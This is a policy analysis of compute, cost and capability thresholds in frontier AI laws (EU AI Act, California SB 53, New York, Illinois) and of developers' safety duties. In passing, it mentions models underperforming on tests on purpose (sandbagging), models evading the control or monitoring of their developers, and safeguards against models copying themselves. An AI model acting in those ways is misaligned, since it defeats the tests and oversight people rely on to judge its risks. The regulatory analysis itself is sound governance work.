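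These examples are weak because they compare parameters rather than compute. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. By the formula above, Llama took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP and Falcon about 3.8 × 10^24. Falcon is more than 22 times as large but used only about five times as much compute. This gap still supports Hooker's point that compute does not determine which model is better. But both models are well below 10^25 FLOP, so they do not show that the top-tier thresholds covered the wrong models.

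Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes a similar reply. It accepts that smaller models sometimes outperform larger ones, but argues that the most capable language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in those models first. This argument was strong when GPT-4 was a leading model, but it has become weaker as developers have found other ways to improve their models.

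Hooker also objects that neither Executive Order 14110 nor the EU AI Act explains why its threshold is set at 10^26 or 10^25. Known problems, such as toxic text and leaks of private data, also get worse with size among models far below either threshold. Heim and Koessler would address privacy and copyright through rules for every general-purpose model, and discrimination largely through rules about use. The thresholds would then be needed only for large-scale harm. This division is sensible, but it does not justify the specific numbers.

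Heim and Koessler offer a partial explanation for the choice of threshold. In mid-2024, a threshold of 10^26 was above almost every existing model and so was aimed at future ones, whose abilities nobody had yet seen. A threshold of 10^25 covered the best models of the day, and 10^24 would have added a wide safety margin but burdened many harmless models. On this account, the choice reflects how cautious lawmakers wanted to be, not how dangerous a model at the threshold is. Researchers could not have told them how dangerous it would be because, as Hooker rightly says, nobody has been good at predicting which abilities appear at which scale.

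Hooker also complains that laws define FLOP so loosely that developers can exploit the gaps, and that a measure stops being useful once people have a reason to manipulate it. The Commission's annex has since addressed some of this for the EU. The state laws say which stages of training to include but not how to calculate the compute. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, from Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, raises a related worry that a threshold gives companies one more reason to find ways of using less compute. That is true, but the effect is probably small. Compute for a large training run costs tens of millions of dollars or more, so developers already have a far stronger reason to economise than the wish to avoid publishing a safety framework.

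Hooker would replace the fixed line with one that covers a set percentile of the models released each year, and would judge models by an index of several measures rather than compute alone. Cohere's policy primer, *The Limits of Thresholds*, makes similar recommendations. An index would probably track risk better, but a developer cannot know its percentile until it has seen what its competitors release, or its score on a capability test until it has a model to test. An index is therefore better suited to the second stage of a law than to the first. Heim and Koessler also want a second stage, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether a crude first stage is worth having.

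### Revenue, spending and capability

A cost test may spare small firms, but it is less definite than a compute test. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, assuming an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, a price they call optimistic. Their figure implies the chips run at about 70% of top speed. At 40%, the same training would cost about $125 million. SB 1047's test could therefore have covered only the less efficient of two developers that did the same amount of training.

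Illinois legislators considered a pure cost test in HB 3506, a bill that would have applied to anyone who trained a foundation model with $100 million of compute at prevailing cloud prices. Using market prices prevents a company like Google, which owns its chips, from reporting a lower internal cost. But it also makes the law's scope depend on rental prices. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so a fixed $100 million line would exempt larger and larger models unless legislators kept lowering it.

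The Michigan bill adds up a developer's compute costs over a year instead of counting only its largest model. This would cover a company that trains many mid-sized models, and it is closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion spending trigger. Total spending is harder to keep below a threshold than the compute for a single model, because splitting the work between models does not reduce it. But total spending does not identify which of the company's models is dangerous.

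Revenue is the easiest of these figures to check, since companies already report it for other purposes. It has almost nothing to do with how dangerous a model is, so it makes sense only alongside another test, which is how the three states use it. Even then, it may not spare the firms legislators had in mind, because a company that can pay for 10^26 operations is not small. The $500 million line mostly exempts well-funded laboratories with little revenue, whose models could be as capable as anyone's. A test that counted either revenue or spending would cover these laboratories without affecting any small firm.

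Capability tests come closest to what legislators care about. If the worry is that a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, the obvious approach is to test whether it can. Heim and Koessler accept that test results track risk better than compute does, but they list several reasons not to use them as the first filter:

- Small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's answer, and researchers disagree about which tests are adequate.
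- A failed test does not prove that the model lacks the ability, because a better tester might have drawn it out.
- A company can choose tests that suit it, and the company or even the model itself can underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.
- Nobody can run the tests until at least part of the training is over.

The last of these is decisive for duties that apply during training, such as protecting the weights. The others matter less if a compute threshold has already brought the company under the law, because a regulator can then ask how it ran its tests.

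Some proposals combine compute and capability in a single figure. "Effective compute" measures how much compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with older methods. If a new technique halves the compute needed, a model trained with that technique using 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The measure is attractive in principle, and some companies use it to decide when to run safety tests. But the result depends on the performance measure chosen, and an outsider would need confidential details to check it. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it for now.

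The number of users is a better guide to some harms than to others. A fault in a model with 100 million users can hurt many more people than the same fault in one with few users. This is presumably why the EU counts reach among its criteria for designation and presumes a high impact at 10,000 registered business users. User numbers are a poorer guide to the risk from theft, because someone could steal a model that only its developer's staff can use.

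None of these general tests deals well with small specialised models, which were one of Governor Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047. Heim and Koessler are unsure that the separate biological threshold in Executive Order 14110 was a good idea. Specialised biological tools need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, so many laboratories could cross any useful threshold, and data quality seems to matter more for these tools than compute. The three state laws have no separate biological threshold. A list of specific dangerous abilities might work better for biology, though it would bring back all the difficulties of testing.

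### How many models a fixed threshold will cover

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed each compute threshold. They start from the total computing power available for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. That rate is a weighted average of 6.3, the past growth rate of training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models, and 3.4, a rate from a detailed forecast of chip supply. They give the second figure three times as much weight and acknowledge that this weighting is subjective.

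They then assume that 40% of the total goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the next two years. The largest model of each year takes between 5% and 50% of that training compute. Past data suggest that models within a factor of ten of the largest take about 90% of the training compute, those in the next factor of ten about 9%, and so on down. The simulation fills each size range with randomly drawn models until it has used up the compute for that range, and then counts the models above each threshold. Kumar and Manning ran it 1,000 times. The table gives their median forecasts for the total number of models released by the end of each year, with 90% intervals in brackets:

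| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

When Kumar and Manning applied the method to 2020–2023, all the true counts fell within their 90% intervals. This is weaker evidence for the forecast than they think, because they used data from the same years to build the model. The forecast also depends on spending continuing to grow and on developers continuing to put most of their training compute into a few very large models. If developers shift compute to many smaller models, or to experiments and serving customers, the number of models above 10^26 could be much lower.

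The figures are not a count of the models the law will cover. They include models available only in China, and image and video generators that may not count as general-purpose under the EU AI Act. They leave out modified models whose new providers might have duties of their own. Epoch AI's database also omits less prominent models, though this matters less near the frontier.

Even so, the forecast suggests quite different workloads for the two kinds of regulator. The AI Office supervises models, and under the median forecast almost 50 new ones would cross 10^25 FLOP in 2028, compared with about 20 in 2025. California's main duties fall on large developers, and a single company may account for many of the 81 models above 10^26 FLOP. The company can cover all of its models with one safety framework, although it has to publish a separate report for each release.

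Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that moves with the frontier. If a law covered only models within a factor of ten of the largest one so far, their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a range of about 6 to 35. A regulator could plan its staffing around that. But a model would escape the law once someone built one more than ten times larger, even though it was just as dangerous as before. A moving threshold therefore suits a law meant to give early warning of new abilities. It is a poor fit for a law meant to control a known danger, such as help with biological weapons. That threshold should depend on what a model can do.

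## Revising thresholds as training methods change

A fixed compute threshold gradually stops covering the models that legislators meant to regulate, because developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less computation. Better algorithms and cleaner data reduce the pretraining needed for a given ability. Reinforcement learning, distillation and longer computation at run time add ability that the pretraining total does not reflect. A law can continue to cover the intended models only if someone has the power to revise its threshold, or if another test covers the models that the threshold misses.

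### How fast the line drifts

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly compute needs fall. Most tests of AI models become too easy within months or a few years, so they first combined 38 tests into a single scale and placed 179 models on it. They then assumed a simple relationship between a model's capability score C and its training compute F:

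C = k log F + b

Here k is the amount of capability that extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the training methods. A comparison of Meta models that used the same methods but different amounts of compute gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed score therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

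If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and less than 10^25 after a little more than 15 months. A developer could then build a model with that ability while staying below both California's threshold for a frontier model (10^26 FLOP) and the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk (10^25 FLOP).

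Sixfold is only a central estimate. The value of k comes from three families of four Llama models each, and the annual factor ranges from 1 to 50 depending on the family and the statistical error. An older estimate of about threefold, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses, would lengthen the 15 months to 25. Data from the Llama 3.1 family alone give about 20-fold, which would shorten them to nine, though Ho and colleagues are suspicious of that figure. They also assume that methods improve equally fast at every scale, which they could not test. The sixfold estimate is too uncertain to write into a statute, but a fixed threshold would hold for long only if the true factor were at the very bottom of the range.

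CSIS lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 among the models that Epoch AI puts above 10^26 FLOP. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, released less than six months later, as 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, a gap equal to about a year of progress by leading models. If the compute estimates are right, California's definition covers GPT-4.5 but not the more capable GPT-5.

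Much of this improvement came from reinforcement learning, which changes how much ability a developer gets from each operation. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) calculates that a model has 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information to learn from per hour in this kind of training than in pretraining. Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when leading developers turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length before they answer. The timing is consistent with these changes having caused the speedup but does not prove it. The laws count operations from both kinds of training equally. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that Executive Order 14110 did not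 specify whether fine-tuning counted.

Distillation further weakens the link between training compute and capability, because a small model can acquire much of what a large one learned. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because the compute used in the final training run may explain little of what these models can do, but regulators still have to account for them.

### Compute spent when the model runs

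None of the thresholds counts the compute a model uses after training. Ord's rule of thumb in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) is that each tenfold increase in run-time compute improves performance about as much as a fivefold increase in pretraining compute, though estimates of that equivalent increase range from about threefold to tenfold.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP, and a user then lets it run 10,000 times longer than usual on a problem. By Ord's rule, it performs like a model trained with 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4), or about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Even at the bottom of the range, the equivalent is 10^26 FLOP. Yet the compute used to train the model is still only a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

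The rule overstates the problem in some respects. Extra computing helps most with long tasks and with tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and coding, and many methods stop improving results after a point. It is also expensive, so nobody will run a model at 10,000 times the usual cost for every customer. But an attacker may need only a few good answers. For example, an attacker looking for a serious flaw in widely used software can check the result and may be willing to pay a lot for it.

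Legislators could add run-time compute to the total, but Ord objects that the threshold would then depend partly on how people use the model, which the developer cannot know in advance. Ord also considers a two-part threshold, which would cover any model above 10^26 FLOP and any model above, say, 10^24 FLOP whose later training prepares it to reason at length. This would be easier to apply, though Ord worries about its complexity. It is probably also too broad now, because developers give most serious models that kind of training, which would make the lower number the effective threshold.

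Ansari (2026) looks instead at supervising models while they run, in *Beyond Training*. Ansari finds that 15 of 20 methods rely on technology that at least one large provider already uses commercially. The methods work against a customer of modest skill when the provider cooperates, but none is adequate against a provider with the resources of a state. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy far more than monitoring training runs does. Like Heim and Koessler, Ansari would keep training thresholds only as a first filter.

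### Leading models below the American line

Until recently, outsiders had to infer the drift from estimates. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. He also reported that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high, and that better algorithms had contributed more than compute to recent progress. Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

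CSIS reports that, as of May 2026, Epoch AI tracked only three models above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2025 was seven models above 10^26. Epoch AI's count is probably incomplete, because it can estimate compute only when it has enough information about a model. But if its estimates for other companies are also too high, the true number could be even lower than three. CSIS infers that SB 53 would in practice cover only those three models and their two developers.

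That inference may be too narrow. SB 53 also applies to developers who have begun training a frontier model, even if they have not released it. Kaplan's "most" allows for some Claude models above the threshold, and someone replying to backslashN guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, are among them. If even one model is above the threshold, Anthropic is a frontier developer under California law.

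The definition has no expiry date, so a company that has crossed the line remains a frontier developer even if its later models use less compute. Most of the duties, however, concern frontier models. Suppose that a company trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations in 2025, and in 2027 releases a better one that it trained from scratch with 6 × 10^25. On the wording of SB 53, the duties would apply as follows:

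| Duty | Does the company still have it? | Does it cover the new model? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Yes, if revenue in the previous year exceeded $500 million | Not necessarily, because the framework has to apply only to frontier models |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Yes, on the same revenue condition, for any frontier model still in use | No |
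| Publish a report at release | Yes, for its next frontier model | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Probably not, because the definition depends on a frontier model being involved |
| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and protect whistleblowers | Yes | Doubtful, because the law defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models |

An employee who warned about the new model might therefore have to rely on general labour law. The result would differ if the company had trained the old model further to make the new one, because California's total includes the compute for the original. For the same reason, Kaplan's figure can be used to determine a Claude model's legal status only if Anthropic counted operations the way the statute does.

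The gap is wider for a company that has never crossed the compute threshold. It could build one of the best models in the world with 8 × 10^25 operations, earn billions from it and have no duties under any of the three state laws. The revenue test would not cover it, because that test applies only to companies that are already frontier developers. The practical loss may be small for now, since the leading developers publish much of this information voluntarily, but legislators passed these laws because they didn't want to depend on voluntary disclosure.

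Training runs that need less compute are also harder to detect from outside. backslashN worries that international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters may already be out of date. According to the reply, this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require, and matching a model like Fable would still take about 10^26 operations with the newest methods, though that figure is a guess. Developers can also spread training over several smaller sites. In response, Rahman mainly proposes requiring registration of computing clusters whose speed or memory exceeds set limits.

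### Amending the threshold and designating models

Legislators who want to update a compute threshold must first decide what it is for. If the largest training runs kept growing at the roughly fourfold annual rate that Heim and Koessler reported, a threshold meant to follow the frontier would have to rise from 10^26 to 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP over two years. A threshold meant to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability would have to fall to about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP over the same period if efficiency improved sixfold each year. The two thresholds would differ by a factor of almost 600, so no single revision could serve both purposes.

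Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to raise or lower the Act's threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including algorithmic improvements. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a legal measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. But Ansari notes in the earlier paper on hardware that the Act has no formula for automatic adjustment, and cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 with periodic reviews. A higher threshold would reduce the AI Office's workload, which Kumar and Manning forecast will grow quickly. After Kaplan's disclosure, that benefit doesn't seem to justify the change, because a higher threshold could remove the presumption from many of the strongest models available.

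The Commission could instead leave the threshold alone and use its power to designate individual models, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its expert panel. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) notes that only one of the Act's criteria for designation concerns compute. It also argues that high capability is necessary but not sufficient for designation, because the model must also pose a systemic risk, which the Act defines separately. On that reading, the Commission would need evidence of likely harm in addition to test scores.

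*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein-generating model, even though it was trained with about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold. The argument rests partly on the unusual kind of data ESM3 takes in and produces. It may be harder to show that ESM3 is a general-purpose model at all, since the Commission's guidelines describe such models as generating language, or images or video from text. If it isn't one, the Commission cannot designate it. The power to designate therefore only partly answers Governor Newsom's objection that small specialised models might be just as dangerous.

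The Commission's power to designate models is more useful for a small general-purpose model, and *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) concludes that such mechanisms go some way towards making the Act future-proof. But designation takes more work than the presumption, which applies as soon as a developer's total training compute passes 10^25 floating-point operations. To designate a model, the Commission has to learn about it, gather evidence and defend its decision against a company that knows far more. If ordinary progress produces dozens of strong models that fall below the threshold, designating them one at a time will be slower than lowering it.

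California's agencies have neither power. The Department of Technology's annual review, first due by 1 January 2027, can lead only to recommendations to the legislature. An early version of SB 53 would have required the attorney general to send the legislature a proposal for dealing with developers that had fewer resources, or were well behind the frontier, if they might create substantial catastrophic risk. CSIS compares this process to the Commission's power of designation, but calls it slower and more democratic. The comparison overstates the attorney general's role, because bringing any of these developers under the law would still have required a new statute.

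Annual review suits changes that take years to matter. If training efficiency improved sixfold a year, however, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by more than half in the six months after a review. A legislature could shorten the delay by letting an agency lower the threshold within fixed limits, or designate a model as covered until the next legislative session. The first review should at least examine why some of the year's leading models may not legally count as frontier models.

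### Company tests and capability tests

A threshold that applies to companies rather than models is less sensitive to changes in training methods. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate companies by their research spending, Anthropic would be covered whether its best model took 10^25 or 10^27 operations to train. Research spending might not fall even if training needs less compute, because companies can put the savings into more experiments. Kaplan still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

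Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, apply a similar idea to a stricter rule, one that would limit the total compute a company spends on improving its models. They propose a definition that leaves out some safety research and product work, so that a company can still use its remaining compute for those, though they note that counting everything the company does would be simplest. In unclear cases, they would rather count too much than too little, because companies will relabel their work if that gets it exempted. A regulator could use the same definition to decide which companies a disclosure law covers, without limiting anyone's compute.

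Neither version covers a small company that builds a strong model cheaply. To do that, a law needs some measure of what models can do, and this is getting harder to measure. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, conclude that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are becoming harder to measure.

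Combined indices such as the one from Ho and colleagues don't depend on a single test that may become too easy, but they aren't precise enough to decide who has a legal duty. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of about 154, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4. If a law set its threshold at 155, nobody could be confident which side the model was on. A single score also hides specialisation. For example, Claude models do better at coding than their overall score predicts, and worse on one test that uses images. When Ho and colleagues tried their method on simulated data, it usually detected a sudden doubling in the pace of progress within three months, but it also raised false alarms in 38% of the simulations where no doubling occurred. That error rate may still be acceptable for deciding when to review a threshold.

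### Limits based on pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that sits between compute and capability. To calculate pretraining loss, a developer gives the model text that it did not see in training and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

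loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(actual next token)

Perplexity is e raised to the loss. A loss of 0.76 gives a perplexity of about 2.1, which means the model's uncertainty is on average roughly that of a choice between two equally likely tokens. A better algorithm lowers the loss even if training compute stays the same. Developers can also measure the loss before post-training begins, when most capability tests are not yet useful.

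*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. The paper proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

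METR's analysis shows why Pachocki considers this urgent. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the recent one.

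The recent rate is based on only a few models released over several months, so it could easily change. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

Comparing companies is harder than following one company over time. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 225. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 300, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.75. The second model looks far more advanced only because it splits the text into more tokens.

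Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion. The companies would also need to use the same test text, because each has so far tested on its own code. Kaplan therefore warns against comparing Anthropic's figures directly with OpenAI's, and compares only how quickly they fall. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an independent body could create a shared data set fairly easily. They write for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress.

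Better measurement would not solve the problem that pretraining loss leaves out everything that happens afterwards. Kaplan compares OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's own capability index:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but ranked third on capability. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A loss limit set just below GPT-4's level would therefore have barely slowed OpenAI during a period of rapid progress.

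A limit might also make developers rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous than the pretraining it replaced. This is a serious objection to using loss alone. Larsen and colleagues add that further training may be able to turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more capable systems without crossing the limit.

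Companies could also manipulate the measure. Kaplan warns that choices about training and the test's format can shift it. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its loss on that text is infinite. Anyone would notice this trick, but a company could worsen the loss more subtly through its choice of training data. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to see whether the loss quickly improved. Even then, they might disagree with the company about whether an unusual training method was an honest choice.

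Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies will accumulate unused progress if they keep improving their algorithms but can't use the improvements in a large training run. Someone could steal that progress, or a company could use it all at once when the limit rises. They still think the proposal would be better than nothing, because the delay is valuable and developers could add other limits later, but they would prefer a version that also restricted the search for better pretraining algorithms. Kaplan would rather combine measures of general capability, of the ability to evade monitoring and of how much AI speeds up AI research, and proposes sharing such data with OpenAI and other developers.

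Loss could probably be used as a reporting requirement sooner than as a limit. A law could require each covered company to confidentially report its model's loss on a shared test set when pretraining ends. Companies would have less reason to manipulate the number if it did not restrict them, and the regulator would learn that a much stronger model was coming even if training it had taken little compute.

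## Writing duties to plan, disclose and report

Legislators mostly agree on what the developers covered by a law should have to do. CSIS compared nine schemes for frontier AI: six state bills, the EU's Code of Practice, the commitments that AI companies signed in Seoul in 2024 and a proposal from Anthropic. Under all nine, a developer is expected to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess its models' risks and reduce them. The schemes differ on how well a developer has to do this and who decides whether it has.

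The state laws largely require a company to write its own plan, publish it and follow it. The EU AI Act also requires the company to assess and mitigate systemic risk, whatever its plan says. CSIS explains that legislators left the details to a code because generative AI was so new. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) provides those details in a chapter on safety and security, which applies only to models with systemic risk. Its other two chapters cover transparency and copyright. Signing is voluntary, and most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act, and a company that has not signed must still meet the Act's requirements some other way.

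The three state laws share most of their wording. The table compares their main duties for large frontier developers with those in the EU:

| Duty | EU (Act and Code) | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the authority | Notice about each model | None | Company statement every two years | Company statement every year |
| Safety framework | Full text to the AI Office, public summary where necessary | Public | Public, and "in detail" | Public, from 2028 |
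| Report at release | Full report to the AI Office, public summary where necessary | Public | Public | Public, with machine-readable summaries |
| Report incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Report incidents that threaten imminent death or serious injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |

### Telling the authority

In the EU, the notice concerns a particular model that will cross the top-tier threshold. A company that has signed the Code must finish its safety framework within four weeks of sending the notice and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market.

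New York and Illinois instead require a large frontier developer to file a statement about itself. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, requires the statement to give the company's names, addresses and main owners, and three people whom officials can contact. A privately held company must list everyone with a stake of 5% or more. The Illinois statement has the same contents, and both states charge the companies for running the scheme. A new model does not in itself require a new filing, although both agencies can ask for more information on the form. California has no registration, so its Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, has no official list of the companies that should send them.

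### What the framework must cover

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the framework to cover ten topics. The company must describe how it draws on recognised standards, how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, and how it reviews all this before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. Other topics include the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, the response to incidents and the management of risks from internal use. New York and Illinois use the same ten topics.

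All of these duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk". The three laws define it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
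- carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that is already public in much the same form, lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

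The definition is less precise than its figures of 50 people and $1 billion suggest, because a company still has to guess how likely such an incident is. It also excludes some very harmful uses. If thousands of fraudsters used a model to steal $2 billion in small amounts, the thefts would fall outside the definition because there would be no single incident. The laws also treat expert help differently from autonomous action. They cover a model that helps someone make a nerve agent, but if a skilled hacker directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, the attack has human oversight and appears to fall outside the definition, however much damage it does. This is odd, because legislators passed the laws partly out of concern about hacking.

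The EU's definition of systemic risk, which Samwald and colleagues quote from the Act, sets no minimum number of victims. It covers risks that are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely through products built on those models. The impact must result from the models' reach or from their actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.

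Under the Code, a company must always consider four such risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The cyber risk includes making attacks easier for human hackers. Manipulation means distorting what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do, and no state law covers it. The company must then look for other systemic risks, and the Code's examples include risks to public mental health and economic security, and the concentration of power. A company could put a lot of effort into that search and learn little, but the four fixed risks at least prevent it from leaving out the obvious ones.

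### Assessing and reducing the risk

California requires large developers to explain how they "approach" risk assessment and mitigation, while New York's amended law requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" both. New York officials could therefore more easily reject a framework that covers a topic in two vague sentences. But none of the three laws prescribes a particular test or sets a level of risk above which a company must not release a model.

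The Code prescribes a process, which a company has to complete at least once before it puts a model on the market:

1. Identify the systemic risks and write scenarios of how each might cause harm.
2. Analyse each risk, using tests of the model and other evidence, and estimate its probability and severity.
3. Decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.
4. If not, add safeguards and start again.

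The company decides what risk is acceptable by sorting it into measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do. In biology, for example, a company might set one tier at explaining published laboratory methods and a higher one at guiding an untrained person through the production of a known pathogen. It must say in advance what safeguards each tier would require, and estimate when it will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier its models have reached. It must also leave a safety margin, since tests can miss abilities and users can get around safeguards.

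The Code's testing requirements are fairly demanding. Testers must draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, which may mean retraining it or giving it extra tools. They must have access to the version with the fewest safeguards and enough time to test it, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. Outside evaluators must normally take part too.

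A company can skip some of this work for a model that is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks (apart from negligible differences), raise no materially different risk scenario and have no known feature that makes it materially riskier. This exemption keeps the process reasonable for a company that releases many small variants, but it relies on benchmarks that may not show a new danger.

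Under the EU rules, a company that concludes that a model's risk is unacceptable may not proceed. It has to withhold, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards and assess it again. No state law contains an equivalent rule, although a company's own framework may. Even in the EU, the company proposes the test of acceptability and applies it first, but unlike under the state laws, it has to justify both steps to a regulator, the AI Office.

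### Securing the model

The state laws require the framework to describe how the company protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering, but set no minimum level of protection. The Code sets a minimum by requiring security that can withstand insiders and a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The company must also plan for any other attackers it expects. Intelligence agencies would be an obvious example for a leading developer, but the Code does not name them.

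The Code then lists security objectives and a way to meet each one. For instance, a company should keep a register of every device that stores the weights, encrypt them in storage and in transit, run background checks on staff with access to them, and isolate models so that they cannot copy themselves elsewhere. It can use another method that achieves the same objective. These duties do not apply to a model less capable than one that anybody can download, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing it.

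### The report at release

In all three states, the report on a new or substantially modified frontier model is due no later than the model's release. The basic report gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions, the company's website and a way to contact the company. Readers can learn little from this about the model's dangers, but a large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. Companies can put all this in the "system cards" that many already publish with new models.

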